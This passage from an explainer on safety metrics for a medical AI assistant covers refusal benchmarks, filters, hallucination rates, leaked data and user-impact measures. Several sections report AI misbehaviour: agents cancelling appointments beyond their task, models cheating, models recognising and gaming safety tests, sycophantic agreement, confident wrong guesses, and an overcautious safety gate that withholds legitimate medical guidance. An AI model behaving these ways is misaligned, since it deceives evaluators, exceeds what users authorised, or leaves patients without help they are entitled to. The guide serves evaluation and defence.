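The benchmark in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the health assistant's work and does grade refusals. It contains 1,100 harmful medical queries in ten categories of equal size, including deliberate overdose, covert poisoning, drug interactions and harm to a fetus. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds removed the implausible ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% have a professional or forensic framing, such as a claim to be writing a toxicology report.

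A model judge scored every response on four measures:

- *Unsafe response rate* is the share of queries that get any unsafe medical content, even if it is partial or hedged.
- *Actionable harm rate* is the share that get concrete guidance someone could follow, such as specific doses.
- *Refusal adequacy* runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether a refusal prevents the harm and explains itself. A bare "I cannot help" scores 0.5.
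- *Safe helpfulness* also runs from 0 to 1 and rewards useful, clinically appropriate guidance that leaves out the harmful details.

The table gives results, in per cent, for seven of the models.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Actionable harm | Refusal adequacy | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6 | 1.5 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
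| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8 | 5.6 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7 | 18.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 48.1 |

Further training on medical data can make a model much less safe, which should worry anyone who plans to build a health product on a medical model. UltraMedical, in the last row, is the Llama model from the second row with such training, which raised its unsafe response rate from 1.6% to 61.2%. An increase this large is not inevitable, since another medical version of Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 4.8%. A team that adapts a model to its subject should therefore repeat the whole refusal test afterwards, even if the original model passed.

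Overall rates also don't show where failures occur. Grok 4.3 gave unsafe responses to 75.5% of the queries about chemical or biological weapons that were phrased in medical terms. Each category makes up a tenth of the benchmark, but this one accounts for nearly nine tenths of Grok's unsafe responses.

The ranking of the better models is less certain. On 200 responses that people also labelled, the judge agreed with them 91% of the time about what was unsafe, which is not accurate enough to separate models a few points apart. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one place and GPT-5-mini in another. The researchers tested the filters on 1,000 harmless clinical questions but scored the models only on harmful queries, so a model that politely refused every question and recommended a doctor could do very well. This may partly explain why a small Llama model from 2024 beats GPT-5.5, but the benchmark's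 results cannot confirm this.

### When a filter replaces a good refusal

Li and colleagues also put filters in front of the models. When a filter classified a query as unsafe, it blocked the query from reaching the model and returned a standard refusal. Here are the results for two models.

| Model | Filter | Unsafe responses | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 1.6% | 96.2% |
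| | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None | 38.9% | 65.3% |
| | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 22.9% | 33.2% |

For the Llama model, Llama Guard prevented about 16 unsafe responses in 1,100 and replaced roughly a thousand good refusals with a stock message. OpenAI's moderation service did worse, blocking 46% of the queries without lowering the unsafe response rate. Almost all the queries it blocked were ones the model already handled safely. Llama Guard was far more useful with Mistral, which gave unsafe responses to more than a third of the queries.

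Refusal adequacy did not show the loss in safe helpfulness. It rose from 98.1% to 99.8% when Llama Guard protected the Llama model, even though the rubric gives a bare refusal only half marks. The finding therefore depends on the safe helpfulness scores, for which the paper reports no comparison with human labels. A decline is still easy to believe, since the fixed message contains no clinical guidance.

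The size of the loss depends on the message the user receives, which the product team controls. The assistant's filter could return a crisis line for self-harm and the poison centre's number for an overdose, or pass the flagged request to the model with an instruction to withhold quantities. Reviewers should grade both what the user sees and what the model would have written without the filter, because the filter's recall doesn't measure whether the replacement is better or worse than the model's own response.

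### Agreeing with false beliefs and acting outside the task

Even when a model answers an allowed question, it can show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. To measure this, the health team can ask each question twice, once neutrally ("Do antibiotics help with a cold?") and once with a false belief ("I know antibiotics will clear up my cold, so which should I ask for?"). If the model answers 190 of 200 neutral questions correctly but agrees with the false belief on 19 of those 190, the sycophancy rate is 10%. The test set also needs questions where the user's belief is correct, because otherwise a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

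A model can also fail by going ahead with a request when the user has left out something important, such as a child's weight in a question to a health assistant. Scale AI found that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned before answering and only 37% of the time when it did not. The team should therefore test the model with the reasoning setting its users will get.

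Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also take actions that nobody authorised. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a free appointment slot next week, and the agent might cancel an existing appointment to make room. The *out-of-scope action rate* is the share of runs in which the agent takes at least one such action. As with harmful answers, the rate depends on which runs are counted. An agent that oversteps in 12 of 400 test runs has a rate of 3%, but if all 12 were among the 60 runs with an obstacle it could get around by overstepping, the rate for those runs is 20%. The team should also record how many tasks the agent completes, since an agent that stops at every obstacle would never overstep.

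Published rates often measure something slightly different from the behaviour a product team needs to track. Gray Swan reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. An agent can cheat without leaving its task, for instance by inventing a result, and it can leave its task without cheating. The cheating rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would act outside its task, for example by cancelling somebody's appointment.

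### When a model recognises a test

All these rates come from tests, and current models often recognise when they are being tested. Their reasoning may mention the test and include a guess about its purpose. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

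*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, contrary to the obvious worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

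Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's true purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. For example, an agent that believes the test measures persistence might treat a restriction as a puzzle to solve. The experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change the results, but it doesn't prove that they cause the whole gap between tests and real use, since the two sets of situations may differ in other ways.

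Other models can behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding is compatible with the OpenAI result, because the added line hinted at what the test measured as well as revealing that it was a test.

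Test recognition can therefore raise or lower a safety score, and by different amounts for two versions of the same model. The health team cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points, but it can make its prompts look less like a test. A prompt that begins "A 54-year-old man presents with chest tightness" reads like a medical exam, whereas a real user might type "dads chest feels tight since lunch, shud i worry". If the model refuses 96% of forbidden requests in the first style and 90% of equivalent ones in the second, the 90% is the better guide to how it behaves in live traffic.

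### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic prompts are those that users have already written. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes past conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off at a certain point and has the new model write the next reply. Reviewers or a judge then label the replies. The team learns before release how the new model would have responded to past users, and the prompts contain few signs of a test.

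OpenAI tested replay on GPT-5.4. For the kinds of bad behaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is a strong argument for using replay to predict whether an update will make a model's behaviour better or worse.

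Replaying conversations is a weaker method for rare harms. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own comparison and recommends traditional tests for severe risks of low prevalence. At the health assistant's rate of 70 harmful answers per million conversations, replaying 100,000 conversations through the complete product would produce about seven. Chance alone would often give anything from 3 to 12, so the team might not notice even a doubling of the rate. If two of the 70 are at level 4, the expected number in the replay is 0.2, so the team still needs written prompts to test how the model handles requests for a fatal dose.

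A replay sample must include conversations that the input filter blocked, or it will contain almost none of the plainly forbidden requests. Only the new version's next reply is realistic, because the user's later messages responded to what the old model wrote. For example, if the new version asks for a child's weight where the old one guessed a dose, the log won't contain the user's answer.

Privacy is another problem, since even edited conversations about health are sensitive. Outside researchers usually have no access to private traffic, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could replace it. A hospital or regulator checking the health assistant would face the same lack of access. Public chats could supply realistic wording, but their mix of requests would differ from the assistant's, so the resulting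 rates would need reweighting before anyone applied them to its patients.

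## Output: hallucinations, harmful content and leaked personal data

A model can give a false answer to a question it was right to accept. At the output layer, the team checks what users receive after filtering for false statements, content that the policy forbids, and personal data about people other than the user. False statements are the hardest to count, partly because people use "hallucination rate" for at least four different quantities.

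### Four meanings of "hallucination rate"

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| False-claim rate | False claims / all checkable claims |
| Answer error rate | Answers with at least one false claim / all answers |
| Unsupported-claim rate | Claims that the supplied documents do not support / all checkable claims |
| Wrong-guess rate | Wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined answers) |

Suppose the assistant tells the parent of a feverish child: "A 16-kilogram child can have 240 milligrams of paracetamol per dose. Leave at least four hours between doses, and give no more than four in 24 hours. It usually starts to work within an hour. It also thins the blood." The answer contains five claims, and the last is false. The database page covers only the first three. For this one answer, the false-claim rate is 20%, the unsupported-claim rate is 40% and the answer error rate is 100%.

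The claim about how soon the medicine works is true, but the page does not support it. A claim can also be supported but false, as it would be if the page gave an outdated dose and the assistant copied it. A low unsupported-claim rate therefore shows that the model rarely makes claims its documents don't support, but someone still has to keep those documents correct.

A small false-claim rate can produce a large answer error rate. If each claim is false with probability *q*, and the *n* claims in an answer are independent, then

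share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 2% of claims are false, each answer contains 20 claims, and errors are independent, 33% of answers will contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.98²⁰). In practice errors tend to cluster. For example, a model that misidentifies a medicine will get several facts about it wrong. The share of answers containing an error could be as low as 2%, if every false claim fell in an answer that was wrong throughout, or as high as 40%, if no answer had more than one false claim. The team should measure both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain a false claim, since it can't calculate one reliably from the other.

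Answer length also affects the false-claim rate and the answer error rate differently. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, its false-claim rate is 10%. Adding ten obvious truths lowers the rate to 5% without helping anyone. Padding does not improve the answer error rate, but very short answers tend to score better on it.

### Extracting and checking claims

To calculate the first three rates, a person or a model has to break answers into claims and check each one:

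1. Take the whole answer as the user saw it, with the question and any documents the assistant used.
2. Split it into statements that can each be true or false. The sentence about the gap between doses and the daily limit becomes two claims.
3. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It also thins the blood" becomes "Paracetamol thins the blood."
4. Set aside anything that is not a factual claim, such as sympathy or a question to the user.
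5. Look for evidence. To test support, use only the documents the assistant had. To test truth, use an independent source.
6. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence, and record the passage that settles it.
7. Send uncertain claims, and a random sample of the rest, to a person who knows the subject.

The checker can go wrong at several of these steps. If it shortens "adults can take two tablets" to "people can take two tablets", it turns a true claim into a false one. If it splits one simple sentence into four trivial claims, it inflates the denominator. If it searches the open web, it may find a popular page that repeats the model's mistake. If the checker is itself a model, it may share the misconception that caused the error and accept the claim with little scrutiny.

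The team should report claims that have no evidence either way separately from claims that the evidence contradicts. If 90 of 100 claims have support, 2 are contradicted and 8 have no evidence either way, the false-claim rate is 2% or 10%, depending on whether the 8 are counted as false.

Small errors by the checker also add up over a long answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 18% of 20-claim answers that contain no errors. The correction for an imperfect judge works for claims as well as conversations, but the team has to measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity on individual claims.

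Even a perfect claim-by-claim check would not detect omissions. For example, the answer about paracetamol does not mention that many cold remedies contain the same drug. For common questions, a clinician can list the warnings that an answer must include, and reviewers can count how often one is missing.

### Reporting abstention with accuracy

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can guess or *abstain*, meaning it declines to give a specific answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

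| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Correct when it answered | Wrong-guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | 99% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never abstains. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy rewards this guessing, because abstentions never count as correct.

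An error rate alone has the opposite weakness. The research paper *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The team therefore needs the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers.

For the health assistant, reviewers should also sort declined answers by whether the assistant had the information it needed. If a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight, the assistant is right to ask for it, but declining is a failure when the parent has given the weight and the database page lists the dose. Suppose the assistant declines 200 questions in a sample and could have answered 120 of them from its database. A campaign to reduce wrong answers could easily increase that 120, and nobody would notice unless reviewers counted these cases.

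### AA-Omniscience at the end of 2026

The best-known current figures for wrong guesses come from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced it, describes it as a test of what a model can recall without tools or supplied context. The current version has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

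Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted), which leaves correct answers out of the denominator. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

| Model and effort setting | Wrong-guess rate |
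|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The two GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy, 79%, and its net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it does not get right. Because both scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

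Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two most accurate models on the benchmark, but of the questions each fails to answer correctly, it answers more than half wrongly instead of declining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate of such wrong answers. A small model can score well on this measure by declining most of the questions it can't answer, even if there are many of them.

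The rate can even get worse when a model improves. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a wrong-guess rate of 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, and its rate rises to 75%. Users see the same number of wrong answers and 20 more correct ones.

Comparisons over time need the same version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that it guesses more than its predecessor.

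### Error rates on realistic traffic

Laboratories also check answers to the kinds of requests real users send. In 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reported these figures for models that could search the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
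| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For gpt-5-thinking, these figures imply about 7.5 claims per answer. If its errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one, far more than the 4.8% in the second column. That column counts only major errors, which may explain most of the gap, and errors clustering in the same answers may explain some of the rest. The last column would reveal a model that lowered its error rate by saying less.

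Later figures show how much the results depend on the method. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, a second-hand account of an OpenAI system card, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of answers, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim is three quarters lower than in the 2025 chart, but its error rate per answer is one and a half times as high. A change in the model is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions, so the prompts or the grading probably changed.

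OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the method. OpenAI used three sets of prompts. One represented fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, another contained conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and the third consisted of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the answers for errors, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim.

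GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. The flagged conversations probably overstate the improvement a little, because mistakes are partly random and even the model that made the original ones would avoid some of them on a second attempt. But Sol improved about as much on the other two sets, so this effect can't be the main reason for its lower error rate.

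OpenAI warns that these rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. The prompts are realistic in wording and subject, but OpenAI chose ones on which models are likely to fail.

None of these rates is comparable with an AA-Omniscience result. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% and gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% don't show that the newer model is 13 times worse. AA-Omniscience asks hard questions and allows no searching, while the ChatGPT figures cover ordinary requests with browsing. The denominators also differ, since AA-Omniscience's leaves out everything the model got right and ChatGPT's includes every claim.

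To turn a wrong-guess rate into the share of all answers that are wrong, the team would need to know how often the model gets its own users' questions right:

share of answers that are wrong = (1 − accuracy) × wrong-guess rate.

A wrong-guess rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to 1.2% of patients' questions if the assistant's model could answer 98% of them correctly, and to 24% if it could answer only 60%. Both figures assume that the model guesses as readily about medicines as about the benchmark's subjects.

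The health team can use AA-Omniscience to judge what a model might do when the medicines database has no relevant page. For everything else, the team needs to measure the rate of unsupported claims on its own traffic.

### How CareGuardAI checks medical answers before release

Most of these measurements are made after the fact, but *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that scores each medical answer before the patient sees it. A small model, Phi-3.5, first sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important facts are missing, it can ask the patient multiple-choice questions. It then gives the main model, GPT-4o-mini, instructions such as "do not prescribe".

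Two copies of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the draft. One rates clinical danger from 1 (minimal) to 5 (life-threatening), on a scale adapted from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The other rates the risk of hallucination from 1 to 5. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the draft back with comments, up to three times. If the draft still fails, the system replaces it with advice to see a professional. An answer takes 13.8 seconds on average.

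| Test set | Cases | Passed both checks with CareGuardAI | Passed both checks with GPT-4o-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench, adversarial patient questions | 466 | 98.7% | 84.5% |
| MedSafetyBench, adversarial safety prompts | 450 | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| MedHallu, questions prone to hallucination | 200 | 99.5% | 60% |

The instructions seem to prevent most failures. Across all 1,116 cases, the final check blocked only eight answers, and few drafts needed rewriting. On MedHallu, removing the first model and its instructions cut the pass rate from 99.5% to 39%.

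These pass rates should not be read as safety rates, because the models that screen answers before release also produce the scores. If the hallucination checker misses a false claim, the system releases the answer and the evaluation counts it as reliable. Nasarian and colleagues tested the checker separately on MedHallu, which pairs each question with a true answer and a hallucinated one. Its AUROC was 77%, which means it would give a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. At its best cut-off, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.5%. If precision and recall were equal there, it would miss about one hallucinated answer in five. A checker with that error rate cannot establish that 99.5% of answers are free of hallucinations. It is also weakest on plausible errors, which patients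 are least likely to question.

No clinician checked the scores, and some of them look too strict. In one example, a woman six months pregnant asked whether she could take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini told her to consult her healthcare provider, mentioned that low doses may be recommended for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, and warned against regular or high doses. The system rated this answer 4 for danger because it "prescribes medication", although the paper cites guidelines that recommend aspirin for women at high risk.

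In another example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. The first draft gives doses although the parent has not provided the child's weight, so the system rightly stops it. The rewritten answer says medicines may help, their use depends on age and weight, and it is best to consult a professional. It passes both checks but includes no dose and no question about the child's weight. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be too cautious with low-risk questions, but they did not measure how often this happens. The health team would need that figure before using such a gate.

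### Metrics for the output filter

An output filter needs at least three metrics, and two of them pull against each other.

| Metric | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate after filtering | Forbidden answers that reach the user / forbidden prompts tested | 10 / 500 = 2% |
| Wrongly blocked answers | Allowed answers that the filter blocks / allowed answers it checks | 14 / 465 = 3% |
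| Leaked records per million answers | Leaked personal records / answers sent × 1,000,000 | 60 / 5,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 12 |

The first two rows continue the earlier test, in which the model answered 465 of 500 allowed prompts and 40 of 500 forbidden ones, a violation rate of 8%. The filter caught 30 of the 40 forbidden answers, so its recall was 75% and the violation rate fell to 2%. It also blocked 14 good answers to allowed prompts. The model had already refused 35 allowed prompts, so 49 of the 500, or 9.8%, went unanswered.

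The team should record the violation rate both before and after filtering, since developers often publish only the rate before filtering. OpenAI ran the content tests in its August 2026 card without system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the previous ChatGPT model in every category except gore and disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI applies an extra safeguard against disallowed sexual content in the product. A company that buys the model for its own product may not get that safeguard, in which case the rate before filtering is the relevant one.

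If the assistant displays text while the model is still generating it, the filter may block an answer after the user has read the dangerous part. Reviewers should count such an answer as a violation, even if the filter logged it as blocked.

Wrongly blocked answers are easy to study because the filter has already collected them. If it blocks 5,500 answers a week, reviewers can read a random 300 and estimate how many were harmless. The errors probably do not affect all users equally. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li et al., 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes research which found that toxicity detectors rely too much on mentions of minority groups, so they flag harmless sentences and miss subtle hate speech. Models trained on older collections of harmful content also did poorly on real conversations with chatbots. A filter that relies too much on such mentions might block an answer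 about HIV tests for gay men and pass one that politely tells a patient not to bother a doctor. The team should therefore calculate the rate of wrongly blocked answers separately for topics that involve minority groups.

### Counting leaked personal data

For a health service, a *leaked record* could mean any item of personal information about an identifiable person that the user did not provide and has no right to see. The user's own name and a clinic's public telephone number do not count. A filter that flags anything resembling a name or number will catch both, so it needs a list of permitted contacts and access to the conversation to exclude them.

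The metric counts records because one answer can expose many people. In the invented example, 15 of 5,000,000 answers leaked a total of 60 records, which is 3 leaking answers and 12 leaked records per million answers. If next week a single answer prints a list of 400 appointments, the rate of leaking answers falls to 0.2 per million, but the rate of leaked records rises to 80. Engineers can use the first rate to see how often the fault occurs, and the service can use the second to see how many records it exposed.

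Random sampling is nearly useless for finding leaks this rare, as it is for other rare harms. The team can instead scan every answer automatically and plant invented patients in a test copy of the system. If testers ask for these patients' details in 500 different ways, the model might include them in 20 answers. If the filter blocks 17 of those answers, its recall on planted leaks is 85%. Using invented patients also avoids exposing real people's data during testing. But invented records are usually neater than real ones, and a filter that recognises a date of birth in a standard format may miss a description such as "my neighbour Ann, the one with the kidney transplant".

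### Weighting errors by consequence

In a plain error rate, a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date. But a tenfold error in a child's dose could kill, while giving the wrong year for a leaflet's last revision would probably harm nobody. Here are invented results for two versions of the assistant, each tested on 1,000 answers.

| | Wrong dates | Wrong doses | All errors | Weighted total, one dose = 100 dates |
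|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 1 | 41 | 140 |
| Version B | 20 | 4 | 24 | 420 |

Version B makes 41% fewer errors, but its weighted total is three times as high. The weight of 100 is a judgment, so the team can check whether it decided the result by finding the weight *w* at which the two versions tie. Solving 40 + *w* = 20 + 4*w* gives *w* of about 6.7. Anyone who thinks a wrong dose is at least seven times as bad as a wrong date should therefore prefer version A, whatever exact weight they choose. However, version A gave only one wrong dose and version B only four, so chance could explain the difference, and the team should test more dosage questions before choosing.

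Reviewers should weight each error by its likely consequence rather than by the type of fact. A wrong date for a patient's second rabies injection is serious, while a wrong dose of a harmless throat lozenge may not matter. The same applies to leaked data, since exposing a stranger's HIV result is worse than exposing a first name. The four-level severity scale in the team's policy already makes these distinctions, so reviewers can give each error a level and apply one weight per level.

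A weighted total can still improve when the number of level 4 errors rises. If level 1 errors have a weight of 1 and level 4 errors a weight of 1,000, removing 1,100 confusing sentences would more than offset one additional answer that could kill someone. The team should therefore keep its separate count of level 4 errors.

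## User impact: what happens to the people who use the product

The severity level given to an answer is a prediction of how much the answer will harm the person who reads it. User impact metrics measure what happens to that person, which can be better or worse than predicted.

Suppose the assistant tells a parent to give a child double the correct dose of a medicine, but the parent follows the label on the bottle and the child comes to no harm. Another user asks about a mole, and the assistant correctly says that it sounds harmless but that he should see a doctor if it changes. Within a month, he has asked forty times. Each answer follows the policy, but together they may be feeding an anxiety about his health. A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time would record a serious failure in the first case and none in the second.

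Signs of danger can also be spread over several conversations. A user might ask for the maximum dose of a sleeping tablet on Monday, whether pharmacies share their records on Wednesday, and for help with a farewell letter on Friday. The policy probably allows each request, and only someone who sees all three together would worry, so metrics for this layer need a user's whole history.

### Counting people instead of answers

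Assume that 500,000 people use the health assistant each week, with two conversations each on average. All results in this table are invented.

| Metric | Definition | Weekly result |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected per million | Users who received a harmful answer / all users × 1,000,000 | 40 / 500,000 × 1,000,000 = 80 |
| Repeat exposure | Affected users with harmful answers in more than one conversation / affected users | 10 / 40 = 25% |
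| Reliance on wrong advice | Users who acted on wrong advice / users who received it and answered a survey | 24 / 80 = 30% |
| Complaints per million | Users who reported a problem / all users × 1,000,000 | 150 / 500,000 × 1,000,000 = 300 |
| Distress recognised | Distressed users whose distress the assistant recognised / all distressed users | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Distress answered properly | Distressed users who got a suitable response throughout / all distressed users | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
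| Difference between groups | The same rate, calculated for each group | Minors 100 per million, adults 79 |

The 70 harmful conversations in the earlier examples involved 40 users. Thirty had one each, and ten had four each. If the conversations had involved 70 different people, the leak rate would still be 70 per million conversations, but the rate of affected users would rise to 140 per million users and repeat exposure would fall to zero. The ten people with four harmful conversations each probably have something in common, such as a language or a way of asking, and the team should look for it.

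The number of complaints depends on both how often something goes wrong and how willing people are to complain. If the team moves the "report a problem" button to a more visible place and complaints double, the assistant may be no worse than before.

For the two distress metrics, clinicians also have to look for distressed users in unflagged conversations, because counting only flagged users would always give a recognition rate of 100%.

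The more replies a user receives, the more likely it is that at least one is unsuitable, just as a longer answer is more likely to contain a false claim. If 98% of replies to distressed users are suitable and failures are independent, about 45% of those who receive 30 replies will get at least one unsuitable reply. The team should therefore judge replies over a user's whole history.

The difference between minors and adults in the table means very little because it is based on 2 affected users among 20,000 minors and 38 among 480,000 adults. With only two cases, the 95% interval for minors runs from about 12 to 360 per million, so their true rate could be far below or far above the adult rate. The team needs months of data before it can compare small groups.

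### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The company wrote detailed definitions of these signs, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and estimated how often the signs appeared in real traffic.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
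|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

An article from Santa Clara University puts the number of weekly users at 800 million. That would mean about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so the total would be between 1.2 million and about 3 million.

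False alarms could account for much of the 0.07% figure. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases, but its post gives no error rates for the detector. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,400 would produce that figure even if nobody had psychosis or mania. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

Heavy users have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Each week, it will flag about 0.01% of healthy users who send 10 messages and 0.1% of those who send 100. The heavy users would appear ten times as likely to be in crisis, even though false alarms account for the whole difference.

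A weekly share also can't be converted into a yearly one. If 0.15% of a stable group of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people do so every week, to 7.8%, if different people do so each week.

The estimates also do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people in any large population have suicidal thoughts, and some of them will mention these thoughts to a chatbot that did not cause them.

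OpenAI also reported how much better its October 2025 model responded to people in distress.

| Subject | Fewer unsuitable responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer unsuitable responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
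| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The columns use different baselines and different conversations, so their figures need not match. In the first row, failures fell by 89% on the automated test, from 73% to 8%, and by an estimated 65% in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The August model was therefore likely to score badly, and its error rate on the test does not represent ordinary traffic.

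OpenAI published the reduction in unsuitable responses in real use, but not the rate itself. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how many people in crisis still get an unsuitable response.

Clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so any score depends partly on who gave it. OpenAI also reports over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, but doesn't say whether it measured this per reply or per conversation. If it was per reply, as many as 79% of 30-reply conversations could contain a failure, compared with fewer than 5% if it was per conversation.

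A company also chooses which figures to release. In the Santa Clara article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Adler had already published an analysis of one ChatGPT user's history that reflected badly on OpenAI.

### A conversation of a million words

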